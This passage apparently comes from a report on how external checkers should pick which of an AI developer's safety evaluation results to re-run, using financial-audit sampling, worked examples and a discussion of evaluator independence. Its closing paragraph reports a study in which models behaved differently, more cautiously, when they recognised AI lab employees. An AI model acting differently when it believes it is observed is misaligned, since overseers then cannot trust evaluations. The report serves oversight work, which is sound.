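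Waiting for final results uses up time before release, but the checker can reduce the delay by starting on its risk-based picks while the list is still a draft. The developer could probably have predicted those picks anyway, and fixing a material error early would be a good outcome.

### Do random checks waste effort?

The main objection to a random share is that it spends scarce effort on results that are probably sound or don't matter. The tax simulation by Henderson and colleagues supports this, since 53% of purely random audits changed the tax bill by less than $200, compared with 37% of audits chosen for their predicted yield. Critics also complain that random tax audits burden honest people.

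How much the random share is worth depends on how far the checker trusts its risk criteria, and for AI evaluations those criteria have almost no track record. If an anomaly test catches 80% of wrong results, as assumed in the earlier example, only about one in 86 of the results it doesn't flag is wrong, and a random share hardly seems worth eight person-days. If the test catches only 20%, about one unflagged result in 22 is wrong, and the checker can't discover this without re-running some of them.

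The checker can avoid much of the waste by drawing only from results that bear on safety. Suppose 15 of the 40 do, and both errors are among them. Five random re-runs then have a 57% chance of catching at least one error, up from 24% when drawn from all 40. The checker has to decide for itself which results belong in this group, and it should be generous, since any result it leaves out again has no chance of being checked. It should include results that affect the safeguard level only in combination with others.

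Stratifying the draw by risk area prevents it from missing an area by chance. If the 15 results consist of six on hacking, five on biology and four on automated AI research, three random draws from the full set will miss biology about 26% of the time. Drawing one result from each area avoids this but gives results in the smallest area the highest chance of selection, which the checker must allow for in any estimate of the error rate.

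Pooling results across releases makes that estimate much more precise. After 12 releases with five random re-runs each, the checker has 60 re-runs. If all 60 match, the developer's error rate is probably below about 5%, whereas five matching re-runs from one release could not rule out 17 errors in 40. The IRS began pooling its random audits in 2006, combining three years of them into one estimate. At 12,800 returns a year, that gave it 38,400, close to the 45,000 it had once audited for a single year. Pooling works only if the checker keeps the same definition of an error and the developer's error rate stays fairly steady. If the developer has just rewritten its test software, the older re-runs are much less informative.

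The precedents suggest choosing 10% to 20% of re-runs at random, which is one or two of a checker's ten. Neither precedent comes from AI evaluation, and both involve far longer lists. Two is a sensible start for a checker with new criteria, because those criteria could be as uninformative as the PCAOB's seem to have been in 2023. If pooled results later show errors much more often in re-runs chosen by the criteria than in those chosen at random, the checker can go down to one.

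If a checker can re-run only three results, one random pick uses a third of the re-runs. In its June 2026 report on a small firm, Ernst & Young Limited Corp., the PCAOB (2026) describes choosing three audits by risk alone. A checker with only three re-runs can use the public random number to decide whether to include a random pick. If it includes one in half of the releases, each of the 15 safety results has a one-in-30 chance of a random re-run in any release, and the developer can't tell in advance which releases will include a random pick.

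## How can the criteria be combined into one selection rule?

A checker with time to re-run only one result may have to choose between one just below its threshold, one that looks anomalous, and one that would do far more harm if it were wrong. To compare them, the checker has to put all three on the same scale. Financial auditors do this with a short formula for deciding how closely to examine each part of a company's accounts.

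### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) traces it to three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone at the company checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. An error slips through only if all three things go wrong, so auditors multiply them:

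audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more work. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%.

An AI evaluation's inherent risk depends mainly on how the test works. A test in which the model works for hours with a dozen software tools offers many more chances for error than a multiple-choice test. Pressure on staff also raises inherent risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams may have to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date.

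Control risk depends on what the developer does to catch its own mistakes, such as counting crashed tasks or having a second team read the logs. It can also depend on whether a mistake raises or lowers the score. A developer that investigates only alarming scores has a high control risk for scores that are too low.

The checker fails to detect an error if it doesn't re-run the result, or if the re-run repeats the error. If π is the inclusion probability and d is the chance that a re-run reveals the error, detection risk is 1 − πd. For detection risk to be no more than 12.5%, πd has to be at least 87.5%, so the checker would almost always have to re-run the result, with a method that almost always reveals the error. That is reasonable for a result with a 40% chance of being materially wrong. If inherent risk were 20% and control risk 25%, their product would be 5%, so the checker could meet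 its 5% target without a re-run.

The appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk into the chance that analytical procedures miss an error and the chance that detailed tests miss it. For a checker, the analytical procedures correspond to the search for anomalous scores, and the detailed tests correspond to the re-run. In the earlier example, the anomaly test caught 80% of large errors but only 17% of errors the size of the crashed-task one. With the same 80% and 50% risks, the re-run could miss up to 62.5% of large errors but only 15% of small ones. Looking for anomalies therefore greatly reduces the re-running needed to catch large errors, but reduces it very little for small ones.

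The PCAOB cautions that the model isn't a complete mathematical formula. Multiplying the risks assumes that they are independent, but a developer in a hurry may both make more mistakes and check less. The model also has no rule for choosing which results to re-run when a checker can't do enough re-runs to meet the target. If 15 safety results each had a 40% chance of being wrong, meeting the 5% target for each would take more than 13 re-runs, even if the re-runs never failed. A checker that could do only ten would need another way to choose them.

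### A priority score

To decide how to spend a limited budget, the checker also needs to consider harm and cost:

priority = p × H × d / c

Here p is the chance that the result contains an error that would change the safeguard decision, H is the harm the wrong decision would cause, d is the chance that a re-run reveals the error, and c is the number of days of work the re-run takes. The score is the harm the checker can expect to prevent per day of work.

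The other criteria affect the rule mostly through p. The flip test shows whether p is above zero, and the score's distance from the threshold, divided by the total uncertainty, gives a first estimate of p. An anomalous score raises that estimate. In the earlier example, the anomaly test flagged wrong results eight times as often as sound ones, so a flag would raise a 1% chance of an error to about 7%.

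The score can also help choose how to repeat a test. If the main worry is weak elicitation, an exact re-run might have a 10% chance of revealing the problem and take eight days. Repeating the test with better tools might have a 60% chance and take 20 days. The second option takes longer, but its expected benefit per day is 2.4 times as high.

Psychologists face a similar problem, because they have far more published studies than they can repeat. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines a claim's replication value as the value of knowing whether it is true multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. The paper reviews 85 reports of replications, 68 of which explained the choice of study. Of those 68, 52 mentioned the value of the topic and 51 the uncertainty of the evidence, but only four explicitly mentioned cost and feasibility. The priority score includes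 all these factors, plus the chance that the re-run settles the matter. Isager and colleagues treat that chance as part of a replication's quality, and note that repeating a badly designed study may not reduce uncertainty at all.

Replication value is a version of what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information, the most that someone should pay to learn the truth before deciding. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model with the usual safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, and strengthening the safeguards unnecessarily causes a loss of 10. If there is a 2% chance that a reassuring result is wrong, keeping the usual safeguards has an expected loss of 2, and strengthening them has an expected loss of 9.8. The developer should therefore keep the usual safeguards, and a perfect re-run is worth 2 units because it would eliminate the remaining expected loss.

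If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 20 units from leaving the safeguards as they are and 8 from strengthening them. The developer should now strengthen them without waiting for the re-run, which is worth only 8 units because it can only show that the extra protections are unnecessary. The priority score would put the re-run's value at 20, because it is calculated as if the developer won't change its decision until someone proves the result wrong. The checker should use the score for developers that wait for proof and the lower figure for those that act on suspicion, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

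Isager and colleagues recommend using replication value only to rank studies, not to conclude that one is twice as important as another. They also suggest using the formula to draw up a shortlist and then having people judge the studies on it, since a formula will leave out some concerns. The formula is hard to validate, and they admit they aren't sure what a rigorous test would look like.

### How guesses change the ranking

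A checker will have to guess most of the inputs. Psychologists have tried to use public data instead. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide to planning replications, describes a proposal by Isager and colleagues to use citation counts and sample sizes, and cites a later critique. Evaluation results don't have citation counts, and nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

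The table shows three invented results. The scores give the expected harm prevented per 100 days of work.

| Result | Chance of a decision-changing error | Harm | Chance a re-run reveals it | Days | Score | Score after changing one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 20% | 10 | 60% | 8 | 15 | 7.5 if the chance of error is 10% |
| Virus design | 4% | 50 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 if the harm is 100 |
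| Automated AI research | 10% | 20 | 40% | 10 | 8 | 16 if the chance of error is 20% |

The hacking result ranks first under the original guesses. Halving its chance of error moves it to last, and doubling one guess for either of the other results moves that result to first. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of two about any of these numbers, and by a factor of ten about harm.

The checker can test the ranking by repeating it with each guess halved and doubled. A result that stays near the top throughout is a safe choice. If a result moves in and out of the top group, the checker has no good reason to always include it or always leave it out, so the checker can select among such results at random, giving those that seem riskier a higher chance of being re-run.

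The checker should still write down its guesses before the first re-run. *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, which consulted psychologists about what to consider when choosing studies, argues that the choice should be systematic and openly explained. Written guesses let others see where they disagree and make it harder for a developer to talk the checker out of an awkward choice.

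Dividing by cost means a developer could lower a test's priority by making it expensive to repeat. If a test with a high p × H scores poorly only because of its cost, the checker should ask why it costs so much and whether repeating part of it would be enough.

### Monetary unit sampling

Financial auditors often select items at random, giving larger amounts a higher chance of selection. In monetary unit sampling, they pick individual dollars at random and examine the item each dollar belongs to, so a $1,000 invoice is four times as likely to be examined as a $250 one.

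National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains the procedure. The auditor lines up all the dollars in an account, starts at a random point and picks dollars at fixed intervals. Suppose the account has five items, of $800, $600, $300, $200 and $100, and the auditor wants four picks from the total of $2,000. The interval is $500, so the auditor always examines the two items larger than that. The other three have a 60%, 40% and 20% chance of being examined, respectively.

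The method suits auditors who worry that a company has overstated what it owns. An item recorded at $800 can be overstated by at most $800, so the items with the most room for overstatement are the most likely to be selected. Understating an item makes it less likely to be selected. A $100,000 debt recorded as $100 has almost no chance of selection, and an item recorded as zero has none. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, part of a manual for audit software, recommends the method for accounts with few errors, more overstatements than understatements and no zero items. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* explains that the software counts projected understatements as zero when it calculates the most that an account could be overstated.

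Even in accounting, errors don't always go in the expected direction. In studies of real accounts covered by the National Academies survey, most errors in the amounts customers owed were overstatements, inventory errors were about equally often overstatements and understatements, and errors in the amounts owed to suppliers tended to be understatements.

Sampling in proportion to the reported score would be a serious mistake for tests of dangerous abilities, because the checker most needs to find falsely low scores and this method is less likely to pick low ones. A hacking score of 46% would be about 15 times as likely to be picked as a score of 3%. A score of zero would never be picked, even if the model scored zero because its tools never started.

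The idea is still useful if the checker replaces the reported amount with the harm an error could do. Election auditors have adapted it this way. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots in proportion to an upper limit on the error each could contain, and notes that in financial auditing this limit is the recorded dollar value. A checker can set the weight to p × H, which doesn't fall just because the reported score is low.

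A selection rule can't pick a result that the developer left out of its report, whatever weights it uses. Similarly, the PCAOB says that an auditor can't find items missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor might start from the company's shipping documents. A checker can start from the developer's computing logs, pick some test runs and see whether their results appear in the report.

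### Twelve results and five re-runs

Suppose a developer reports 12 results that bear on safety, and the checker can re-run five. Two are decisive because each lies close to its threshold and could change the safeguard level by itself, so the checker re-runs both with certainty. The PCAOB likewise advises auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving it to a sample.

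The checker then draws three of the other ten. To keep the example simple, all re-runs cost the same and are equally likely to reveal an error, so a result's risk is p × H. A result's inclusion probability is

π = 3 × [(2/3) × share of total risk + (1/3) / 10]

The checker thus allots two of the three draws by risk and one equally among the ten results. The formula simplifies to twice the result's share of the risk plus 10%, so every result has at least a 10% chance. With harm on a scale from 1 to 10, the invented results look like this:

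| Result | Chance of a decision-changing error | Harm | Share of risk among the ten | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking small systems | 25% | 4 | – | 100% |
| Fixing failed lab experiments | 12% | 10 | – | 100% |
| Virus design | 6% | 10 | 30% | 70% |
| Attack on a company network | 9% | 4 | 18% | 46% |
| Automated AI research | 7% | 4 | 14% | 38% |
| Obtaining dangerous materials | 2% | 10 | 10% | 30% |
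| Finding unknown software flaws | 4% | 4 | 8% | 26% |
| Hiding its reasoning | 7% | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| Biology knowledge | 1% | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Writing malware | 2% | 4 | 4% | 18% |
| Training small models | 1% | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| Resisting misuse | 2% | 2 | 2% | 14% |

The last ten probabilities add up to three, the number of draws. If one result had more than 45% of the risk, the formula would give it a probability above 100%. The checker would then re-run it with certainty and recalculate the other probabilities.

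To draw three results, the checker lays the ten probabilities end to end on a line of length three. Virus design covers the stretch from 0 to 0.70, the network attack the stretch from 0.70 to 1.16, and so on. The checker takes a public random number between 0 and 1, say 0.37, and picks the results whose stretches contain 0.37, 1.37 and 2.37, which are virus design, automated AI research and biology knowledge. In practice, the checker should first shuffle the list with another public random number, because in a fixed order some pairs can never be drawn together. In the table's order, for example, the last two results are too close on the line for the checker to draw both.

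Drawing one result at a time, with odds proportional to the probabilities in the table, would be simpler, but it would give virus design only about a 60% chance of selection rather than 70%. The checker needs to know the true probabilities for its estimates.

Always choosing the three riskiest of the ten results would cover 62% of their combined risk. The weighted draw covers 44% on average, and a draw with equal chances would cover 30%. Unlike the fixed choice, the weighted draw can also select the other seven results, which carry 38% of the risk.

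The weighted draw also depends less on guesses. Suppose the chance of a decision-changing error in the test on obtaining dangerous materials is really 4%, not 2%. In a strict ranking, the result would move from fourth place to second, and the checker would go from never to always re-running it. In the weighted draw, its chance of being selected would rise from 30% to 46%.

The checker chooses one of the five re-runs (20%) purely at random, which is at the top of the range that the tax and accounting precedents suggest. The checker can lower that share later by changing the two-thirds and one-third in the formula.

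### Estimating the number of errors

The checker can also use the five re-runs to estimate how many of the 12 results are wrong. Because it is more likely to draw some results than others, it has to count each wrong result as 1 divided by that result's probability of being among the five, then add these up. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

The PCAOB gives a simple example with equal selection probabilities. An auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Each item had a one-in-20 chance of selection, so the auditor estimates total overstatements of $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from items that were certain to be selected, without scaling them up, because those items represent only themselves.

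Suppose the checker finds two errors, one in the test of hacking small systems and one in the test of automated AI research. The first result had an inclusion probability of 100%, so its error counts once. The second had a probability of 38%, so its error counts 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, times. The estimate is therefore about 3.6 errors among the 12 results.

The estimate is right on average because a wrong result with a 38% chance of selection counts as 2.6 wrong results in 38% of draws and as zero in the rest, for an average of one. But any single estimate can be far off. Suppose exactly three results are wrong: hacking small systems, automated AI research and resisting misuse. The checker always finds the first, but whether it finds the other two depends on the draw.

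| Which of the other two errors the checker draws | Estimated number of errors |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 |
| Only automated AI research | 3.6 |
| Only resisting misuse | 8.1 |
| Both | 10.8 |

About half the time, the checker will draw neither and estimate a single error. If it draws the result on resisting misuse, it will estimate at least eight errors. The standard deviation of the estimate is nearly three, as large as the true number of errors.

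A sample without errors is also hard to interpret. If the checker finds no errors, the estimate is zero, and the usual formula for the standard deviation also gives zero, even though the checker can't be certain. In the example, even if the four least risky results were all wrong, the three draws would miss all four more than 40% of the time. The National Academies survey describes how this problem troubled auditors in the 1960s. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, helped develop an early form of monetary unit sampling partly so that auditors could draw a reasonable conclusion from a sample without errors.

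After a single release, the checker should publish the errors it found and the probabilities it used, but treat the estimate as too rough to rely on. Averaging the estimates from 12 similar releases would reduce the standard deviation from nearly three errors to about 0.8. The checker should keep a record of every result's inclusion probability in every draw, because it needs them to calculate this average.

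The checker may also want to use re-runs it has already done for other reasons. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) describes how to build a representative sample around items that an auditor has already checked or definitely wants to include. The method adds or drops items until, among items with similar backgrounds, selection no longer depends on the reported value. For example, hacking tests with low scores would be no more likely to have been re-run than hacking tests with high scores. Five re-runs are too few to balance this way, but the method could help a checker with dozens of past re-runs to reuse.

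### Risk-limiting financial audits

A checker could re-run one result at a time and stop when it knows enough, rather than fix the number of re-runs in advance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for a company's transactions. The auditor wants to estimate what fraction of the total money is misstated, for example to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. After checking each transaction, the auditor recalculates the range of plausible answers and stops when it is narrow enough.

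An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable if an auditor checks it after every draw, because each check is another chance to stop when the interval happens to miss the true misstated fraction. Shekhar and colleagues use a sequence of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true fraction. To build these intervals, they start with an imaginary $1 for each possible value of the fraction and bet against that value on each new transaction. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. They rule out any value against which the bets have reached $20.

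They also show which transactions to draw. The ideal probability is proportional to a transaction's size multiplied by the fraction of it that is misstated. The auditor doesn't know that fraction, but software may be able to predict it. In simulations where the predictions were within 10% of the truth, using them to choose transactions reduced the number the auditor had to check. When the predictions might be poor, the paper recommends drawing by size and using the predictions only to refine the estimate, because the method then learns to ignore them if they are useless. A checker's guesses about p are also predictions of unknown quality, which is another reason not to let them determine the whole draw.

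The method assumes that an error can't exceed the recorded amount. If the checker used danger scores as the amounts, understated scores would break this assumption, because a score can be too low by more than its recorded value. The assumption holds if the checker uses potential harm instead, because an error can at worst make all of that harm possible.

The statistical method saves re-runs only when the list is long. Without statistics, an auditor can check items from the largest down until the rest make up less than 5% of the total. In the worked example, the checker would have to re-run eight of the ten sampled results, and ten of the 12 overall, to get the unchecked share of the risk below 5%. After the five planned re-runs, 51% of the risk among the ten is still unchecked, and three random draws are too few to infer much about it. A checker can still follow Shekhar and colleagues in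 deciding in advance what finding will make it stop or continue.

### When to widen the sample

Re-running more results because one re-run disagreed with the developer's result is like expanding an audit sample after a surprising result. In its manual for audits of US federal agencies, GAO (2026) warns that expanding a sample this way is generally not appropriate unless the auditor planned for it.

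For example, the manual lets auditors who are testing whether staff follow a procedure examine 45 cases and accept the procedure if they find no failures, or examine 78 and accept it if they find at most one. Either plan gives them at most a 10% chance of accepting a procedure that fails 5% of the time. If auditors may respond to a single failure in the first 45 cases by examining 33 more and applying the second standard, that chance rises to about 14%, because the procedure gets a second chance to pass.

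An auditor who finds one failure in 45 is supposed to raise the estimate of control risk from low to moderate, and one who finds two or more should conclude that the procedure doesn't work. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors who find more errors than they expected to revise their risk estimates and reconsider their other tests. The AI example has a 5% target and an inherent risk of 80%. If an error leads the checker to raise control risk from 50% to 100%, the allowable detection risk falls from 12.5% to 6.25% for every result that depends on the same internal checks.

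A checker can therefore widen its sample to look for related errors, but not to dilute the one it has found. It could commit itself to a rule like this before the first re-run:

1. **Look for the cause.** If a re-run differs from the reported score by more than the agreed limit, the checker and the developer compare the two runs task by task.
2. **Follow a shared cause.** If the same software, grader or set-up produced other safety results, the checker examines all of them.
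3. **Draw again if the cause is unclear or specific to one test.** The checker draws two more results from those it hasn't re-run, with fresh probabilities.
4. **Stop sampling after a second error in the new draw.** The developer repeats all the safety tests under observation, and doesn't rely on the old results in the meantime.

The first step guards against false alarms. If each re-run has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, at least one of five will exceed it 23% of the time.

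In the worked example, the hacking test result was wrong because the scoring program counted crashed tasks as failures. The developer used the same program for the tests on network attacks, unknown software flaws and malware. The checker can search the logs of these three tests for crashed tasks before re-running any of them, which takes only hours. It then re-runs only the tests in which crashes could have changed the verdict.

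If the checker can't find a cause, it draws two of the seven results it hasn't yet re-run. With the same division between risk and chance, the network attack now has an inclusion probability of 57%, and resisting misuse has 15%. The checker shouldn't simply add these draws to its estimate of the total number of errors, since it made them only because it had found a problem. Election auditors have methods for samples that grow in stages, which account for the errors found at earlier stages.

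Deliberate misstatement calls for a stronger response than a mistake. The PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily requires auditors to look more broadly at its implications, because someone who falsified one figure may have falsified others. One result falsified by the developer would be enough reason for a checker to go straight to the fourth step.

A developer might also fail to provide the access needed for a re-run. When auditors testing a company's controls can't examine a selected item, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily count it as a failure. If a checker treats blocked re-runs the same way, a developer gains nothing by withholding a model version or logs.

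Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar escalation for their audits of researchers' understanding. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. This is one of the few AI proposals that specify what should happen when a sample reveals a problem.

The rule works only if the checker keeps some time in reserve. A checker with 80 person-days and five planned re-runs of eight days each could reserve 16 days for two more re-runs and spend the remaining 24 on methodology reviews and its own tests. If the five re-runs turn up no errors, it can spend the reserved days on reviews and tests too.

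## What can go wrong even when the selection rule is sound?

In the worked example, the checker could have followed its rule exactly and still never learned of a thirteenth test that the developer had left out of its report.

### Results missing from the list

People who see only the published report usually can't tell that a test or a run is missing. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. They say even a Level 2 audit can miss problems outside its sample and relies on the assumption that the company isn't actively hiding anything.

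Medical researchers register trials before they begin, so others can see which ones never led to a published result. A developer could keep a similar register of its evaluation runs. When a run starts, the test software would record the model version, test, settings and time. When the run ends, the software would record the score or note that the run crashed. The developer would send the checker a hash of the register every day, so that nobody could later delete an entry unnoticed.

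The checker also needs something to compare the register with, such as the developer's computing logs. Suppose the developer made 300 test runs and left 15 of them off the register. If the checker draws 45 runs at random from the logs and looks each one up in the register, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing run. Looking up a run takes minutes, compared with eight person-days for a re-run, so the checker can use a large sample.

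Recognizing a test run in the logs is harder. The same computers also handle training, debugging and everyday use, and a developer hiding a test could label it as any of these. If three hidden tests are among 20,000 jobs, a random sample of 200 jobs has only a 3% chance of including one. The checker can improve these odds by sampling only jobs that opened the files containing the test's tasks. If there are 400 of those, a sample of 200 has an 88% chance of including at least one hidden test.

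This still won't reveal a run on a contractor's computers, a run for which the developer altered both the logs and the register, or a test that the developer decided not to run. To find those gaps, the checker can compare the list with the risks named in the developer's policy and with the tests the developer ran on its previous model, then ask for a written reason for each omission. But the policy may also omit whole subjects. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. The checker therefore needs to reserve some time for tests of its own choosing.

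### Access, timing and payment

A developer can also influence which of the listed results a checker can repeat. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. METR's 2026 assessments show how this happens, because METR has been unusually open about the terms it works under.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to the report, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. But any company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its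 working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

METR called this a pilot and said it wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. If developers could silently withdraw whenever a re-run was going badly, the published reports would show hardly any errors, whatever the true error rate.

METR's later study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

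The company therefore had some control over the study's scope, even though the study had unusually deep access. METR disclosed the change, which a checker should do at minimum when a developer cancels part of its work. Anthropic may still allow the check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on computing power and says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

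Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

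Work that METR had started earlier remained under the old terms. On October 20, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the company's August report. They say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

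In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Critics doubt that people in that position can stay independent. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff and find it hard to criticize them (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

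Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. During the autumn study, one team member disclosed job talks with Anthropic. That person had received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

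These ties are a real risk, but they didn't stop METR from publishing an awkward finding. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR said the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Avoiding the staff isn't a good alternative. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none.

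A checker can reduce this danger by dividing the work. Its staff inside the company learn how the tests work and report what they find. Colleagues who have never worked there set the inclusion probabilities, and a public random number determines which results are drawn. Friendships might still bias the information used to set the probabilities, but they can't affect the draw itself.

Payment can also affect which results get re-run. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and says payment never depends on the results (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but accepts free access and tokens (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). AVERI, the auditing organization where Brundage works, refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using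 their models. Free use of a model matters more for re-runs than for document reviews, because a company that supplies enough for the cheap tests but not the expensive ones has partly chosen which results get re-run.

Brundage has suggested pooling industry funding, or an arrangement in which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage and colleagues also call for standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. These measures would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor, but wouldn't stop it from withholding a model once the auditor had started.

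The rule in the worked example counts a blocked re-run as a failure, but assuming the worst can make a checker less credible. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that some people at Google DeepMind found the website AI Lab Watch's ratings less credible after it rated Google's security poorly because the company disclosed little. A checker can avoid this by reporting blocked re-runs separately from results it found to be wrong. Readers will then know that nobody has shown the blocked scores to be false, and the checker can still count them against the developer when deciding whether to widen the sample.

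### Evidence that is hard to repeat

The most important results can also take the most work to repeat. Suppose a developer reports a trial in which volunteers tried to do dangerous laboratory work with the model's help. The result has a 10% chance of a decision-changing error, the harm from such an error is 50, and a re-run has a 60% chance of revealing it. The re-run would take 60 of the checker's 80 person-days. The trial's priority score is 5 per 100 days of work, compared with 15 for the hacking test in the earlier example, even though the trial's risk, p × H, is 2.5 times as high.

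Even a perfectly run repeat might not show whether the original result was right. If 40% of 30 volunteers succeed with the model and 20% of another 30 succeed without it, the measured benefit is 20 points, with a standard error of about 12. The difference between that benefit and the one measured in a repeat of the same size would have a standard error of about 16 points. The repeat could therefore show no benefit, or a benefit of 40 points, and neither result would be good reason to think the first trial was wrong.

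OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach High capability in areas such as biology or hacking, OpenAI did the retraining itself and tested the results. Few outsiders have the infrastructure and expertise this took, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

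Over several weeks, OpenAI shared test outputs and retraining details with the assessors and collected their recommendations. It changed the final retraining process in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This was probably a better use of the assessors' time than an exact re-run, because they improved the test while OpenAI could still act on the result. Outsiders with enough computing power could repeat the retraining after release, but by then OpenAI could no longer recall the weights.

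But the assessors had to work from the material OpenAI gave them, so they couldn't independently confirm the reported scores. A checker can get closer to a re-run without repeating the whole experiment. It could choose one part of the experiment and the starting conditions, then watch the developer repeat that part on the developer's computers. In a human trial, it could regrade a random sample of the volunteers' work and recalculate the result from the original records. Either approach could expose a grading or counting error, though regrading can't show whether the developer recruited suitable volunteers.

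If the checker can't repeat a result in full, it should keep it on the list, mark it as not re-run, and say why and what it did instead. Suppose a human trial carries half the total risk, and the checker re-runs results that carry 60% of the rest. It has then covered 30% of the total, but if it drops the trial from the list because nobody can repeat it, it will report 60% coverage.

The label will do little good if it doesn't affect the decision. A developer could commit to a wider safety margin for any important result that nobody has re-run, for example by applying stronger safeguards at a score of 40% instead of 50%. For a trial without a clear numerical threshold, staff would have to use judgment, which would leave the developer room to ignore the label.

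### When a re-run repeats a bad test

METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes evidence that re-running evaluations would hardly have affected. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

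The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The results would therefore have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several features that could have pushed answers downward. The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and one table included questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

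Anthropic contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer, but not those whose answers already implied low risk. Four of the five then indicated that the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic's summary still said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups.

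METR also criticized the reasoning, because a model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed it up enough to be dangerous, for example by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction.

If a checker had asked the same 16 people the same questions, it would probably have got the same reassuring answer. It might have noticed the missing response, but the coarse question, the leading wording and the gap in the argument would have remained. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. A methodology review before the re-run could find such faults with much less effort.

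Some faults don't show up in an evaluation's design. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. Krywko writes that the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

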